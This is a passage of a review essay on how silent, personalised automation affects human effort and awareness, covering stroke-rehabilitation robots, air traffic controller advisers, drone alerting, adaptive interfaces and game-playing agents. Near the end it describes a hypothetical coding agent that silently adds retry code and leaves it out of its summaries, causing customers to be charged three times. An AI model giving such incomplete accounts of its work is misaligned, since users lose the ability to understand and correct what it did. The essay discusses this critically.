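Once the assistant handles the climbing conflicts, the controller may stop looking for them. Researchers who expect harm from silent compensation think she will stop. Supporters of adaptive automation think she will keep looking if she gets some of the work back, and those who stress visibility think she will keep looking if she can see what the assistant does. Some of the sceptics would say she is right to stop.

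The best evidence on this comes from robotic therapy. After a stroke, a patient may practise moving a weak arm or leg while a robot pushes or lifts the same limb. The robot corrects the patient's errors without alerting the patient, as the controller's assistant does. Because the work consists of force, researchers can measure how much the patient and the robot each contribute.

Patients often put in less effort when a rehabilitation robot gives them more help. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this slacking and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. Patients can therefore slack without deciding to, and perhaps without knowing.

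### Two learners moving one leg

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) models the person and the robot as two learners that follow the same kind of rule. After each step, the person corrects part of the error by changing how hard her muscles push. She also relaxes slightly, so if there is no error to correct, her effort fades. Her forgetting factor is the fraction of her force that carries over to the next step. With a factor of 0.9 she keeps nine tenths of her force each time, and a lower factor means she relaxes faster.

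To find the robot's rule, Emken and colleagues looked for the force that minimises a weighted sum of the squared step error and the squared robot force. Whenever the robot's force is penalised, its forgetting factor must be lower than the person's, so that it reduces its help faster than she relaxes her muscles. When they made the penalty very small in simulation, the robot never reduced its help. This is a warning for software, because the air traffic controller's assistant can resolve another conflict with almost no extra resources. If a designer scores the assistant only on how far apart the aircraft stay, nothing in the score rewards leaving the controller anything to do.

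An illustrative example shows how the division of work comes about. It simplifies the published model by leaving out the springiness of the leg and the robot's prediction of the next error. Suppose a disturbance of 10 units pushes the leg off course. The person supplies *h* units of force against it and the robot supplies *r*, which leaves an error of

*e* = 10 − *h* − *r*.

Before the next step, both adjust their force:

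next *h* = 0.9*h* + 0.3*e*

next *r* = *f*·*r* + 0.3*e*

Here *f* is the robot's forgetting factor. The forces settle when the next value equals the current one. For the person, that means *h* = 0.9*h* + 0.3*e*, so 0.1*h* = 0.3*e* and *h* = 3*e*. For the robot, it means *r* = 0.3*e*/(1 − *f*). Putting both into the first equation gives

*e* = 10 / (1 + 3 + 0.3/(1 − *f*)).

Without a robot, the last term is 0, so the error settles at 10/4, or 2.5, and the person supplies 7.5. With *f* = 0.7, the last term is 1, so the error is 10/5, or 2, and she supplies 6. With *f* = 0.98, the last term is 15, so the error is 10/19, or about 0.5, and she supplies about 1.6.

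| Robot's forgetting factor | Person supplies | Robot supplies | Error | Error if the robot suddenly stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 7.5 | – | 2.5 | – |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.98 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |

The three robots react equally strongly to errors and differ only in how quickly they reduce their effort. When the robot's factor matches the person's, they share the work equally, and when it is higher, the robot does most of the work. The error gets smaller with each row of the table, so someone who saw only the error would think the last robot was the best. But when that robot stops, the error jumps to more than three times what it would have been if the person had never had help, and she needs five more steps to bring it below 3.

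The final figures also don't depend on where the person starts. Someone who was already supplying 7.5 before the robot arrived would drift down to 1.6, the same level at which a beginner would stop. Even with the robot that relaxes fastest, the person supplies less effort than she would without it, 6 instead of 7.5.

### On the treadmill

Emken and colleagues tested their model on ten healthy people, who walked on a treadmill with a light robot attached to the lower left leg. As the leg swung forward, the robot pushed it upwards with a force of up to about 6% of the person's weight. The push stood in for an injury and at first made people step too high. Over tens of steps, they learned to push down in anticipation. When the upward push unexpectedly stopped, they stepped too low. The size of this after-effect shows how well the person's nervous system has learned to predict the push.

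The same robot then helped by cancelling part of its own push. People made much smaller errors at the start, and the help shrank as they learned. It never reached zero, partly because the robot kept reacting to ordinary variation in people's steps. In a second version, the robot ignored errors within each person's normal range, and its help faded to zero apart from brief bursts when someone stepped unusually high or low. The after-effects were about as large as when people practised without help.

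Four of the ten also walked with a robot whose forgetting factor was 0.90. The average for people in earlier experiments had been 0.76, so this robot was likely to relax more slowly than they did. The robot took over, as the model had predicted. Once their walking had settled, it was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. In the last case, it was pulling the leg down harder than the simulated injury was pushing it up. The after-effects were significantly smaller than after practice without help. These four people had walked with small errors but had learned much less about the force acting on their leg.

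Four people is a very small sample. The factor of 0.76 was an average with a standard deviation of 0.21, so one of the four may have relaxed even more slowly than the robot. Such differences might explain why the robot took over so much more from some people than from others. Emken and colleagues used average values for everyone but pointed out that a robot could measure each person's own. Partner adaptation might therefore reduce slacking as well as cause it, if those measurements determined how fast the robot reduced its help.

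### Stroke patients and a robot that eases off

Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, found slacking in 11 people with long-term weakness in one arm after a stroke. Each wore a robotic frame on the weak arm and followed a target from side to side on a screen. The robot learned from the person's errors how much help that arm needed at each point in space and supplied it, which makes this one of the clearest cases of partner adaptation in this literature.

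The standard version of the robot, which had no forgetting, increased its help until it was carrying nearly the full weight of the arm, even though the researchers had asked patients to take an active part throughout. It did this for mildly impaired patients as well as severely impaired ones, so people who could have lifted much of the weight themselves had stopped doing so. In another trial, patients relaxed for the first five movements, and the robot learned to lift a limp arm. When the patients then started trying, it kept lifting about as hard.

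Wolbrecht and colleagues remedied this by making the robot's help decay by about a tenth each second unless errors built it up again. The robot then gave more help to people with greater impairments and left the less impaired to do more of the lifting themselves. Errors grew but stayed below 2 centimetres on average. They did not test whether patients recovered better as a result.

Patients said they "felt in control" during the training. The researchers attributed this to the robot's softness, since it gave way when a patient pushed against it. But the robot was equally soft with and without the decay, so a patient might feel in control of an arm that the robot was mostly holding up.

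The decay doesn't prevent slacking altogether. *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) tested the same kind of robot, including the decay, with 13 patients who had a weak left arm. These patients normally supported about half the arm's weight. When they also had to watch the corners of the screen for certain symbols, they supported only about a quarter. The robot took on the difference, but the vertical error still doubled. The researchers then added a beep that repeated faster as the error grew. Patients' effort returned almost to its earlier level, and they spotted the symbols about as often as before.

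Secoli and colleagues think the second task overloaded the patients' vision and the sound gave them another way to notice their errors. This fits the third position, since people kept working when they could tell that something was wrong. It also suggests that the controller would be most likely to slack off when she has other traffic to attend to, as she nearly always does. But each task lasted only two minutes, and people might get used to the beeping or come to depend on it.

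Slacking seems to matter for recovery. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, the robot did nothing to counter slacking, and in the other it moved the patient's wrist while the patient stayed passive. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) describes an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less. That is only a correlation, and patients may rely on the robot more because they are recovering badly.

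Not everyone slacks when a robot helps them. The two patients in *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* (2016) stayed equally active over five successive trials with a robot whose help depended on their performance. But engineers still treat slacking as a problem, and *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce it.

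Gradually reducing assistance would be harder in air traffic control. A patient whose arm drifts 2 centimetres off course comes to no harm and feels the error at once. The assistant would have to step in slightly later each week, as long as the controller kept catching the conflicts herself, and it could wait only while there was still ample time to separate the aircraft.

### Help from human teammates

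*Harmful Help* (Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2008) studied a task much closer to the controller's than lifting an arm is. In the study, 272 students worked in 68 teams of four, each team guarding a restricted airspace in a computer simulation. Each member was responsible for one quarter of the area and had to disable enemy aircraft there without hitting friendly ones. Members could also clear enemies from a teammate's quarter, and the researchers counted how often they did this for one particular member, the recipient.

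The researchers varied the recipient's workload rather than directly setting how much help each recipient got. In some teams, the recipient had 72 of the 144 aircraft and the other three members had 24 each. In the rest, everyone had 36. Overloaded recipients got far more help. After a 30-minute round and ten minutes of planning, the teams played a second round.

Recipients who got more help in the first round did less of their own work in the second, after controlling for how much they had done before and how the second round's work was divided. The standardised effect was −0.25. Barnes and colleagues don't give this as a number of aircraft, but converting their figures roughly gives an estimate: a recipient whose teammates had cleared 12 more aircraft for her in the first round would clear about two and a half fewer herself in the second, when the average was 36.

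This effect is modest and relative. The average recipient cleared more aircraft in the second round than in the first (36.0 against 31.3), probably because of practice. Heavily helped recipients therefore did less than their teams' circumstances would predict, but not necessarily less than in the first round. The effect of the help is also hard to separate from the effect of the overload that prompted it. The analysis did not adjust for first-round workload, which was closely tied to the amount of help, so some recipients may have been tired.

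The reduction appeared only in teams where another member could see the recipient's workload without having to check. Barnes and colleagues had predicted this because such a teammate could support the recipient's requests for help. The result suggests that people reduce their effort when they can count on help. Research on inspection work is consistent with this. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) notes that earlier studies had found no loss of effort among people paired with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner could even make people try harder. By that reasoning, the controller's assistant would be a risky partner because it sees all her traffic and is good at its job.

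But the students could see their teammates at work and ask for help, whereas silent compensation happens without the person's knowledge. Barnes and colleagues attributed their result to lost confidence and a weaker sense of responsibility, but measured neither. Both explanations require people to know they are getting help. In the robotic model, slacking requires only that a person's errors stay small, so the model is a better guide to how people respond to help they don't notice.

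Nobody knows whether attention fades the way muscle force does. The assistant resolves each climbing conflict before the controller would have noticed it, so her error in the model is always zero. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, her effort would drop to 8% of its starting level after the 24 climbing conflicts of a single shift. That large a drop is hard to believe, because she still has to scan the same screen for every other kind of conflict and will look at climbing aircraft in the process.

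### When less effort means less knowledge

If the controller does put less effort into finding climbing conflicts, she may have good reason to. *Rehabilitation as a game* (Parodi, Viola and colleagues, 2024) models therapy as a game in which the patient and the robot each try to hit the target with as little effort as possible. Slacking is the patient's best response to a helpful robot in this game, so the robot has to be "lazier than the patient" to draw out more effort. This is a problem in therapy because the patient's effort is the purpose of the exercise. But a controller's purpose is to keep aircraft apart, and if she leaves some conflicts to a reliable assistant, she can spend the time on others. The pilots in Johannsen and Rouse's study may have done something similar when they planned more during an aircraft emergency with the autopilot on.

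A controller who puts in less effort knows less about the traffic only if that effort was how she learned about it and nothing replaces it. If the assistant only saves her from typing instructions, she loses little knowledge. If she stops comparing a climbing aircraft's path with those around it, she gives up the comparison she would have used to spot a conflict. She might still learn of the conflict from a display or a colleague, or by using the time she saved to study the whole sector.

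People can adjust their movements with little awareness of doing so. *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size* (Werner, van Aken and colleagues, 2015) had people move a cursor to a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 20, 40 or 60 degrees. To measure awareness, the researchers asked people to use what they had learned and to hold it back, in either order, because someone who has adapted without awareness can't switch the adjustment off at will. People were more aware when the rotation was large. A follow-up, *Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness* (2019), found very little awareness when the rotation had grown gradually, and concluded that awareness depends on the size of the error a person perceives.

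So people can work against a disturbance without knowing what it is. By silently keeping errors small, a machine removes a person's reason to make an effort. The results suggest that it could also reduce awareness in a second way, by removing the sign that something is wrong. This extrapolates from hand movements, where people have to recognise a rotation, to a job in which they have to understand traffic.

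It is hard to tell from joint performance whether a person has withdrawn effort. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026) describes a robot that estimates what one person's arm can do and helps accordingly. When the load on the arm went from nothing to heavy, biceps activity rose almost ninefold, but movement accuracy barely changed. Presumably, the person's effort could fall just as far with as little change in accuracy.

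In one of the studies in *Control Without Control* (2026), people working with a robot that didn't adapt felt that they were making up for its fixed actions, and one described "putting in all the effort". The adaptive version did more of the adjusting. In the other study, people watched the robot more closely when its behaviour didn't match what they expected. This could mean that people scrutinise a machine less the better it fits them, although the researchers did not test what people knew.

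Neither Emken's team nor Wolbrecht's reported asking people how much of the work the robot was doing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came closer to measuring effort and knowledge together. Its 42 participants looked for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards and marked the defects it found. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person looked at and for how long. The robot marked every defect correctly until the last quarter of the experiment, when it missed five.

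Both the people who worked after the robot and those who worked alone searched almost the entire surface of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. But those who worked after the robot found an average of only 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot kept looking over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

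The robot in this experiment marked its findings openly and treated everyone alike, and finding defects tests perception more than comprehension or projection. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the controller's effort is a good measure of her awareness. She could keep looking at every climbing aircraft, and a recording of her gaze could look normal, while she took in less of what she saw.

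## Does fitting the machine to one person change what that person understands?

Few researchers have tested how a person's understanding changes when a machine tailors its help to their history, as the controller's assistant does. Two European projects came fairly close by giving air traffic controllers advice modelled on their own past decisions.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

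In the first project, MUFASA, researchers asked whether controllers would take advice from a machine that solved conflicts just as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers imitated one with recordings (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*). Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them still in training, solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios. A few weeks later they met the same conflicts again, with what they took to be an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but also safe solution. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work.

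| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers clearly preferred advice in their own style, but they rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256), apparently disagreeing with their own earlier decisions.

None of this shows what the controllers understood. A controller who accepts her own solution a second sooner may have grasped it at once, or she may have looked at it less closely because nothing about it seemed odd. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, so being busy raised acceptance about as much as personalising the advice did. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate what they were accepting. Several of them also said that they tended to base their decisions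 on the display, which marked safe and unsafe headings in colour, and that it led them to cut short their own assessment of conflicts when they were busy.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn repeated the procedure with 14 Swedish participants to try to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions. The nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the advice in their own style and 66.7% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, regardless of style. Some participants admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with.

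The most likely reason for the rejections is that people don't always solve the same conflict the same way. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, looked at how the same 14 people had solved one conflict on four occasions. Eight of them turned one aircraft on two occasions and the other aircraft on the other two. But all five experienced controllers were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned passed in front of the other or behind it. A machine that copied which aircraft a controller turned on one occasion could miss her habit of sending the turning aircraft behind. Before a machine can copy a person's habits, designers have to work out which of her choices are habits, and they can't do that from a log of her actions alone.

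### Personal, average and optimised advice

In the second project, MAHALO, researchers replaced the recordings with machine learning and asked controllers directly whether they understood the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two from the analysis because of errors in their data.

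Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used these solutions to prepare two of the three kinds of advice:

- *Personal* advice followed the individual controller's own pattern.
- *Group* advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- *Optimised* advice ignored what controllers preferred and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

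The advice also came with three amounts of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the suggested heading. At the middle level, they also saw a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. At the highest level, a short text added the reason for the suggestion, including the distance it was meant to leave between the two aircraft. Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, four to six weeks after the manual session. An automated agent handled the routine traffic and found the conflicts, and the controller accepted or changed its advice. (The Swedish controllers could also reject it outright.)

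The controllers then rated how far they agreed with the advice. The kind of advice they preferred changed from one scenario to the next.

| Controllers and scenario | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Higher for optimised advice than for personal or group advice |
| Italy, second scenario | No overall difference between the three kinds |
| Sweden, first scenario | Higher for personal and optimised advice than for group advice |
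| Sweden, second scenario | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimised advice |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with, but the table shows only that it sometimes does. Part of the problem was that the personalised advice was poorly fitted to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each person, so they inferred each controller's pattern from six attempts at the same conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions across those attempts. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice meant to match them, so the experiment can't show what well-fitted advice would have done in that scenario.

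The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and left the aircraft 6 to 8 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came late and left more than 10. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how good the optimised advice seemed to controllers, rather than how they felt about personal advice.

Controllers reported their understanding by rating one statement, "I can understand why the system suggested that solution," from 1 to 6. Ratings differed across the nine combinations in Sweden but not significantly in Italy, and no single comparison between combinations was significant. In Sweden, the group advice seemed hardest to understand in the first scenario and the optimised advice in the second, and controllers also agreed with that advice least. Perhaps people disagree with what they don't understand. But a controller might also say she understands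 a solution because she would have chosen it, in which case the rating measures familiarity rather than understanding.

The amount of explanation had no overall effect on any measure, though if anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more. Westin and colleagues found a plausible reason by grouping controllers by how much space they liked to leave between aircraft. Controllers whose preferred distance was close to the optimised advice mostly liked the advice as much or more when they saw its reasoning. Those who preferred a different distance tended to like it less, presumably because the explanation showed them what they objected to. A controller who rejects advice after seeing the explanation may therefore understand it better than one who accepts it without seeing the explanation.

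No one in MAHALO asked the controllers what the other aircraft were doing, or removed the agent to see how they coped. The agent also showed all of its advice and waited for a response. So the experiment shows how controllers react to personalised suggestions, but provides very little evidence about a machine that acts on a profile without telling them.

Personalised advice may still influence a controller who is free to change it. According to *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's summary of the MAHALO project, such advice risks driving people to solve problems in a particular way. For example, MAHALO always advised turning one aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

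This could distort the profile too. Suppose a controller, deciding alone, would turn the climbing aircraft right in 60% of conflicts and left in the rest. The assistant always suggests a right turn because that is her more common choice. If she accepts half of the suggestions that differ from what she would have chosen, her log will show right turns in 80% of conflicts, although her preference is still 60%. An assistant that keeps learning from this log will predict right turns more confidently, even though it partly created the habit, and she might become more confident about the habit too.

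### A familiar machine and a shared blind spot

One argument for having a machine copy a person's style is that it makes the machine easier to understand. Westin argues that when a machine suggests what a controller would have done, she is likely to assume that it reasoned as she does. The suggestion "makes sense" to her, and she spends less effort working out what the machine is doing and why. She could also predict its next move by asking what she would do. This would help her with projection, the third level of awareness, because future traffic depends partly on what the machine does.

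But the benefit depends on her assumption being correct. Westin points out that two agents can reach the same solution by different reasoning, and nobody can tell which reasoning an agent used from the solution alone. Suppose the controller usually turns the climbing aircraft right because a busy airway lies to the left. The assistant has learned only that she turns it right. On a day when military traffic fills the airspace to the right, she would turn it left, but the assistant will still suggest right. Because she can predict the assistant well on ordinary days, she has no reason to suspect that she will predict it wrongly when the usual turn is a mistake.

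Even when a machine copies a person's decisions accurately, it can also do harm, because it may learn to overlook what she overlooks. In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues accept that a system built to match a controller's style will "sometimes just reproduce human errors".

In an invented example, a controller working alone notices 900 of 1,000 conflicts in time and misses the other 100. Three machines also miss 100 each, and they differ only in which conflicts they miss.

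- The first machine's errors have nothing to do with hers. It misses 10% of the conflicts she misses, as it does of any others, so 10 conflicts get past both of them, or 1% of the total.
- The second machine learned from her decisions and misses 60% of the conflicts she misses. Now 60 get past both, or 6% of the total.
- The third machine's designers trained it on her weak spots, and it misses only 5% of the conflicts she misses. Just 5 get past both, or 0.5%.

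| Machine | Both miss | Only the machine notices | Only the controller notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to hers | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Copies her | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Covers her weak spots | 5 | 95 | 95 |

Testing each machine by itself would show no difference between them. The controller might even prefer the one that copies her, because she disagrees with it on only 80 conflicts, compared with 180 for the first machine and 190 for the third. Westin similarly worries that a familiar style can raise trust regardless of how reliable the system is.

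The conflicts that only the machine notices matter most for her awareness because she could learn from them. The machine that covers her weak spots finds 95 of them, and the one that copies her finds 40. If the machine alerts her to them, covering her weak spots gives her more than twice as many chances to see what she tends to miss. She learns from none of them if it resolves them silently. Losing the machine that covers her weak spots would also do more harm, raising the number of missed conflicts from 5 to at least 100 per 1,000, compared with a rise from 60 to 100 if the machine that copies her failed.

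A machine doesn't have to copy everything about a person. In both MUFASA and MAHALO, the personalized advice was about how to solve a conflict, not whether there was one. The researchers had scripted the conflicts, so a controller's lapses couldn't stop the machine from raising one. A designer could likewise have the assistant search for conflicts in its own way and then suggest solutions in the controller's style. The assistant then wouldn't copy the controller's lapses in noticing conflicts, though it could still copy her mistakes in solving them. If she tends to forget the third aircraft that a turn will affect, the assistant's suggested turns may fail to account for it too.

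### Telling people what they don't already know

An assistant can fit its help to gaps in a person's knowledge without staying silent. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested an assistant that speaks up about what a person probably doesn't know and says less about the rest. They also checked what people believed about the situation afterwards, so their study is the most direct evidence on the question so far.

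In the experiment, 114 people monitored four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as each drone's battery level and altitude, and people had to click any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. Beforehand, people read a briefing that covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. A voice assistant then helped them, but it didn't have time to announce everything.

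For one group, the assistant announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. For the other, it planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered. If someone already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant could say "battery low", which left more time for problems that person didn't expect. People understood these short alerts almost as reliably as full ones (95.3% against 97.9%).

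| | Full alerts in order | Alerts fitted to the person's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught after a thorough briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems caught after a thin briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| All problems caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |

With the fitted alerts, people who knew little about the scene beforehand scored practically the same as people who knew a lot. This is good for safety, but it means a supervisor couldn't have told from the scores which briefings had lacked detail, as they could have with the ordinary assistant.

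After each scene, people marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had become critical. Those with the fitted alerts had caught more problems, but their answers were neither more nor less accurate overall. One participant explained that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues can't say whether people never formed an overall picture of the scene or formed one and lost it. They note that this may not matter when someone only has to act in the moment, but it does matter when they have to hand over, explain or learn from what happened.

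This result counts against a simple version of the worry about adaptation, because help fitted to what people knew improved their performance without measurably reducing their awareness. But the assistant in this study told people about problems and left them to act, so they had to take in each alert. The controller's assistant handles problems itself without telling her. The fitted alerts also relied on knowing what each person had read a moment earlier. An assistant that had to infer what the controller knew from months of behaviour would be wrong more often, and when it wrongly assumed she knew something, it would tell her too little about it.

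The experiment also can't show that fitting the alerts to the person caused the gain, because the planner changed several things at once. It announced different problems, at different times and in shorter messages. Some of the gain may have come from reserving time for problems that arose late. The planner announced 83% of those, and the ordinary assistant announced none.

### The parts of a program people never see

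Software designers have faced a milder version of the same trade-off. A program with hundreds of commands is easier to use if it shows only the ones a person needs, but that person may never learn what else it can do. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, measured both effects with 30 people who had hardly used PowerPoint. Some began with a version that showed only 44 of the usual 260 commands, while others began with the full program. Everyone then did a longer task in the full program.

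At the end, people looked at a list of 25 commands and marked the ones they remembered seeing. Twenty were real commands that neither task had required, and five were made up. The researchers corrected for guessing by subtracting the percentage of made-up commands a person marked from the percentage of real ones. Someone who marked 8 of the 20 real commands (40%) and 1 of the 5 made-up ones (20%) would score 20%.

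People who began with the short menus found the commands they needed faster, but those who had the full program throughout recognised more of the commands they hadn't used. A third group began with a version that kept the unavailable commands on screen, marked with a small x. This compromise had little advantage over either of the other versions. The controller's list of past instructions is a similar compromise.

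The short menus in that experiment were the same for everyone, but Findlater and McGrenere (2010) extended the idea of feature awareness to personalised interfaces in *Beyond performance*. Findlater's doctoral thesis, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, likewise found that personalisation affects whether people recognise features they haven't used, and how well they do on new tasks that need them. So an interface that suits someone's current work can leave them less prepared when that work changes.

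An interface that keeps adapting can also become hard to predict. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, list this among the common complaints about adaptive interfaces, along with people's lack of control over the changes. This limits the argument that a personalised machine feels familiar, since the machine may be easy to predict once it has settled into someone's style but may not be while it is still adjusting.

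Recognising a command's name is very different from understanding traffic, and forgetting a menu item endangers nobody. But these studies measured knowledge separately from performance and found that knowledge could fall while performance rose.

### How an agent learns to fit a partner

The machines described so far relied on researchers to specify what people preferred or knew. Game-playing agents can learn to adapt to a partner on their own through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks have to make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, and the cooks can't talk, so they must agree on a recipe by watching each other.

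Training two agents together doesn't work well, because they develop private habits that nobody else shares. In the researchers' tests, pairs trained this way always succeeded with each other but succeeded only about 19% of the time with unfamiliar partners. People also adjust to their partners, so an agent trained only with partners that never change is poorly prepared for them. The researchers therefore trained their agent in stages:

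1. They wrote simple partners that each stick to one recipe whatever the other cook does.
2. They trained a second set of agents to work with these stubborn partners. Not knowing which recipe to expect, these agents learned to wait, watch and follow.
3. They froze the followers, so that these could no longer learn, and trained the final agent to work with them. During a game, a neural network condenses what has happened so far into a set of numbers, and the agent uses these and the current state of the kitchen to choose its next action.

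The final agent trained with partners that wait, and it learned to commit to a recipe first. In tests with new followers, it committed before its partner in about 80% of games, and the partner went along in 84% of those games. Much of its success at "adapting" therefore came from getting the partner to adapt to it.

In a second version of the game, each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the agent had to find out which. It learned to pick up an ingredient and watch. The partner typically responded after 12 steps if it could use the ingredient, and after 29 if it couldn't. The agent sometimes used this difference to switch to a recipe the partner could make. Like the controller's assistant, but on a smaller scale, the agent detects what its partner can't do and works around it without telling the partner. However, the partners in these tests were programs, so nobody could ask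 them what they had understood.

Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with their agent and with PACE, an earlier agent designed to adapt to its partners. People delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. With the new agent, they felt less rushed and less frustrated, and they rated its adaptation to them an average of 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.56 for PACE. Deliveries became more frequent over the five games of a round with the new agent, but not with PACE.

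The researchers did not test whether people knew which recipe the agent was making, could predict its next move, or could have carried on with a different partner. The improvement within each round could have come from the agent learning about the person, the person learning to follow the agent, or both. If people mostly followed, the high ratings for adaptiveness would show that people can easily mistake a partner that leads smoothly for one that has adjusted to them.

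In an experiment with 60 participants, Flathmann and McNeese found that people actively adapt to AI teammates, even when those teammates change (*Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*). A controller might therefore keep up with an assistant whose behaviour changes over the months, but she can adapt only to changes she notices, even if she notices only their effects. She might learn that her shifts go smoothly when she leaves climbing aircraft alone, without learning why.

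### Preferences and weaknesses

A controller's preference matters when several solutions are safe and none is clearly best. If she likes to turn one aircraft behind another rather than in front of it, an assistant that does the same has little downside for her and may be easier to follow. But it can make work harder for her colleagues. Westin notes that controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, which is easier when everyone solves conflicts in much the same way. A sector arranged to suit one controller may be harder for the next to understand.

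Unlike her style, a weakness is presumably something the controller would rather not have. Copying it would be a mistake, and compensating for it without telling her could keep her from ever correcting it. But an assistant that can't distinguish waiting deliberately from noticing something late might copy a lapse as if it were her style.

The evidence on fitting a machine to a person's preferences is better than the evidence on fitting it to their weaknesses. MUFASA provides fairly good evidence that controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles their own solutions, although the effect shrank in the follow-up and was inconsistent in MAHALO. On weaknesses, the drone experiment shows that people can catch more problems when a machine openly fills gaps in their knowledge, with no measurable loss of awareness over a few seconds. None of these researchers tested a machine that silently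 covered one person's weak spots for months, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the harm the first position predicts.

Westin and colleagues suggest a way to use a person's preferences to help with her weaknesses. A new assistant would first solve conflicts in the controller's own style to earn her trust. It would then gradually introduce better solutions that differ from hers, acting more as a trainer than an adviser. For the controller in the example, the assistant could point out a climbing conflict she hadn't noticed and propose to resolve it the way she usually does. The only unfamiliar thing she would have to take in is the existence of the conflict. Nobody has tested this either, and it would work only if the assistant showed her the conflict before resolving it.

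## Do the findings hold for language-model assistants and agents?

Many people already use software that stores information about them, predicts what they want and does much of the job out of their sight. A language-model assistant answers questions in a chat. An agent uses the same kind of model to plan a task, operate other software and carry out many steps by itself. Programmers were among the first to rely on agents, so much of the research is about programming.

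A programmer might have a problem much like the controller's. Suppose he writes good code but tends to forget that a request to another computer can fail. His coding agent has learned this from months of corrections, and it now adds the missing error handling to whatever he asks for. Its summaries describe the feature he asked for but not the error handling. His programs crash less often. One day a payment service responds slowly, and his program charges some customers three times because the agent's code repeats any request that seems to have failed. He doesn't know that his program repeats requests, so he looks for the fault elsewhere.

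### What differs from a cockpit

An autopilot can do only a few things, and it does them the same way every day. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agents are harder to follow for several reasons. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them beforehand. It writes fluent explanations whose basis is hard to check. Its behaviour can also change between sessions, because the company updates the model or because the agent's memory of the user alters what it looks up and puts first.

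The agent also writes the report on its own work. A programmer usually learns what the agent did from this summary, which can leave things out. The captain of China Airlines 006 could have seen what the autopilot was doing by looking at the control wheel, which moved without anyone having to decide what to tell him. The programmer's equivalent is the record of changed files and commands, but he has to open and read it.

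A programmer can also leave while an agent works, whereas a pilot stays in front of the instruments while the autopilot flies. The important thing is then how well the programmer can work out the situation when he gets back. He often has plenty of time for this, since unfinished code harms nobody while he studies it. That makes his position safer than the controller's, until the agent changes something people are already using, such as a customer database.

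### How an assistant comes to fit its user

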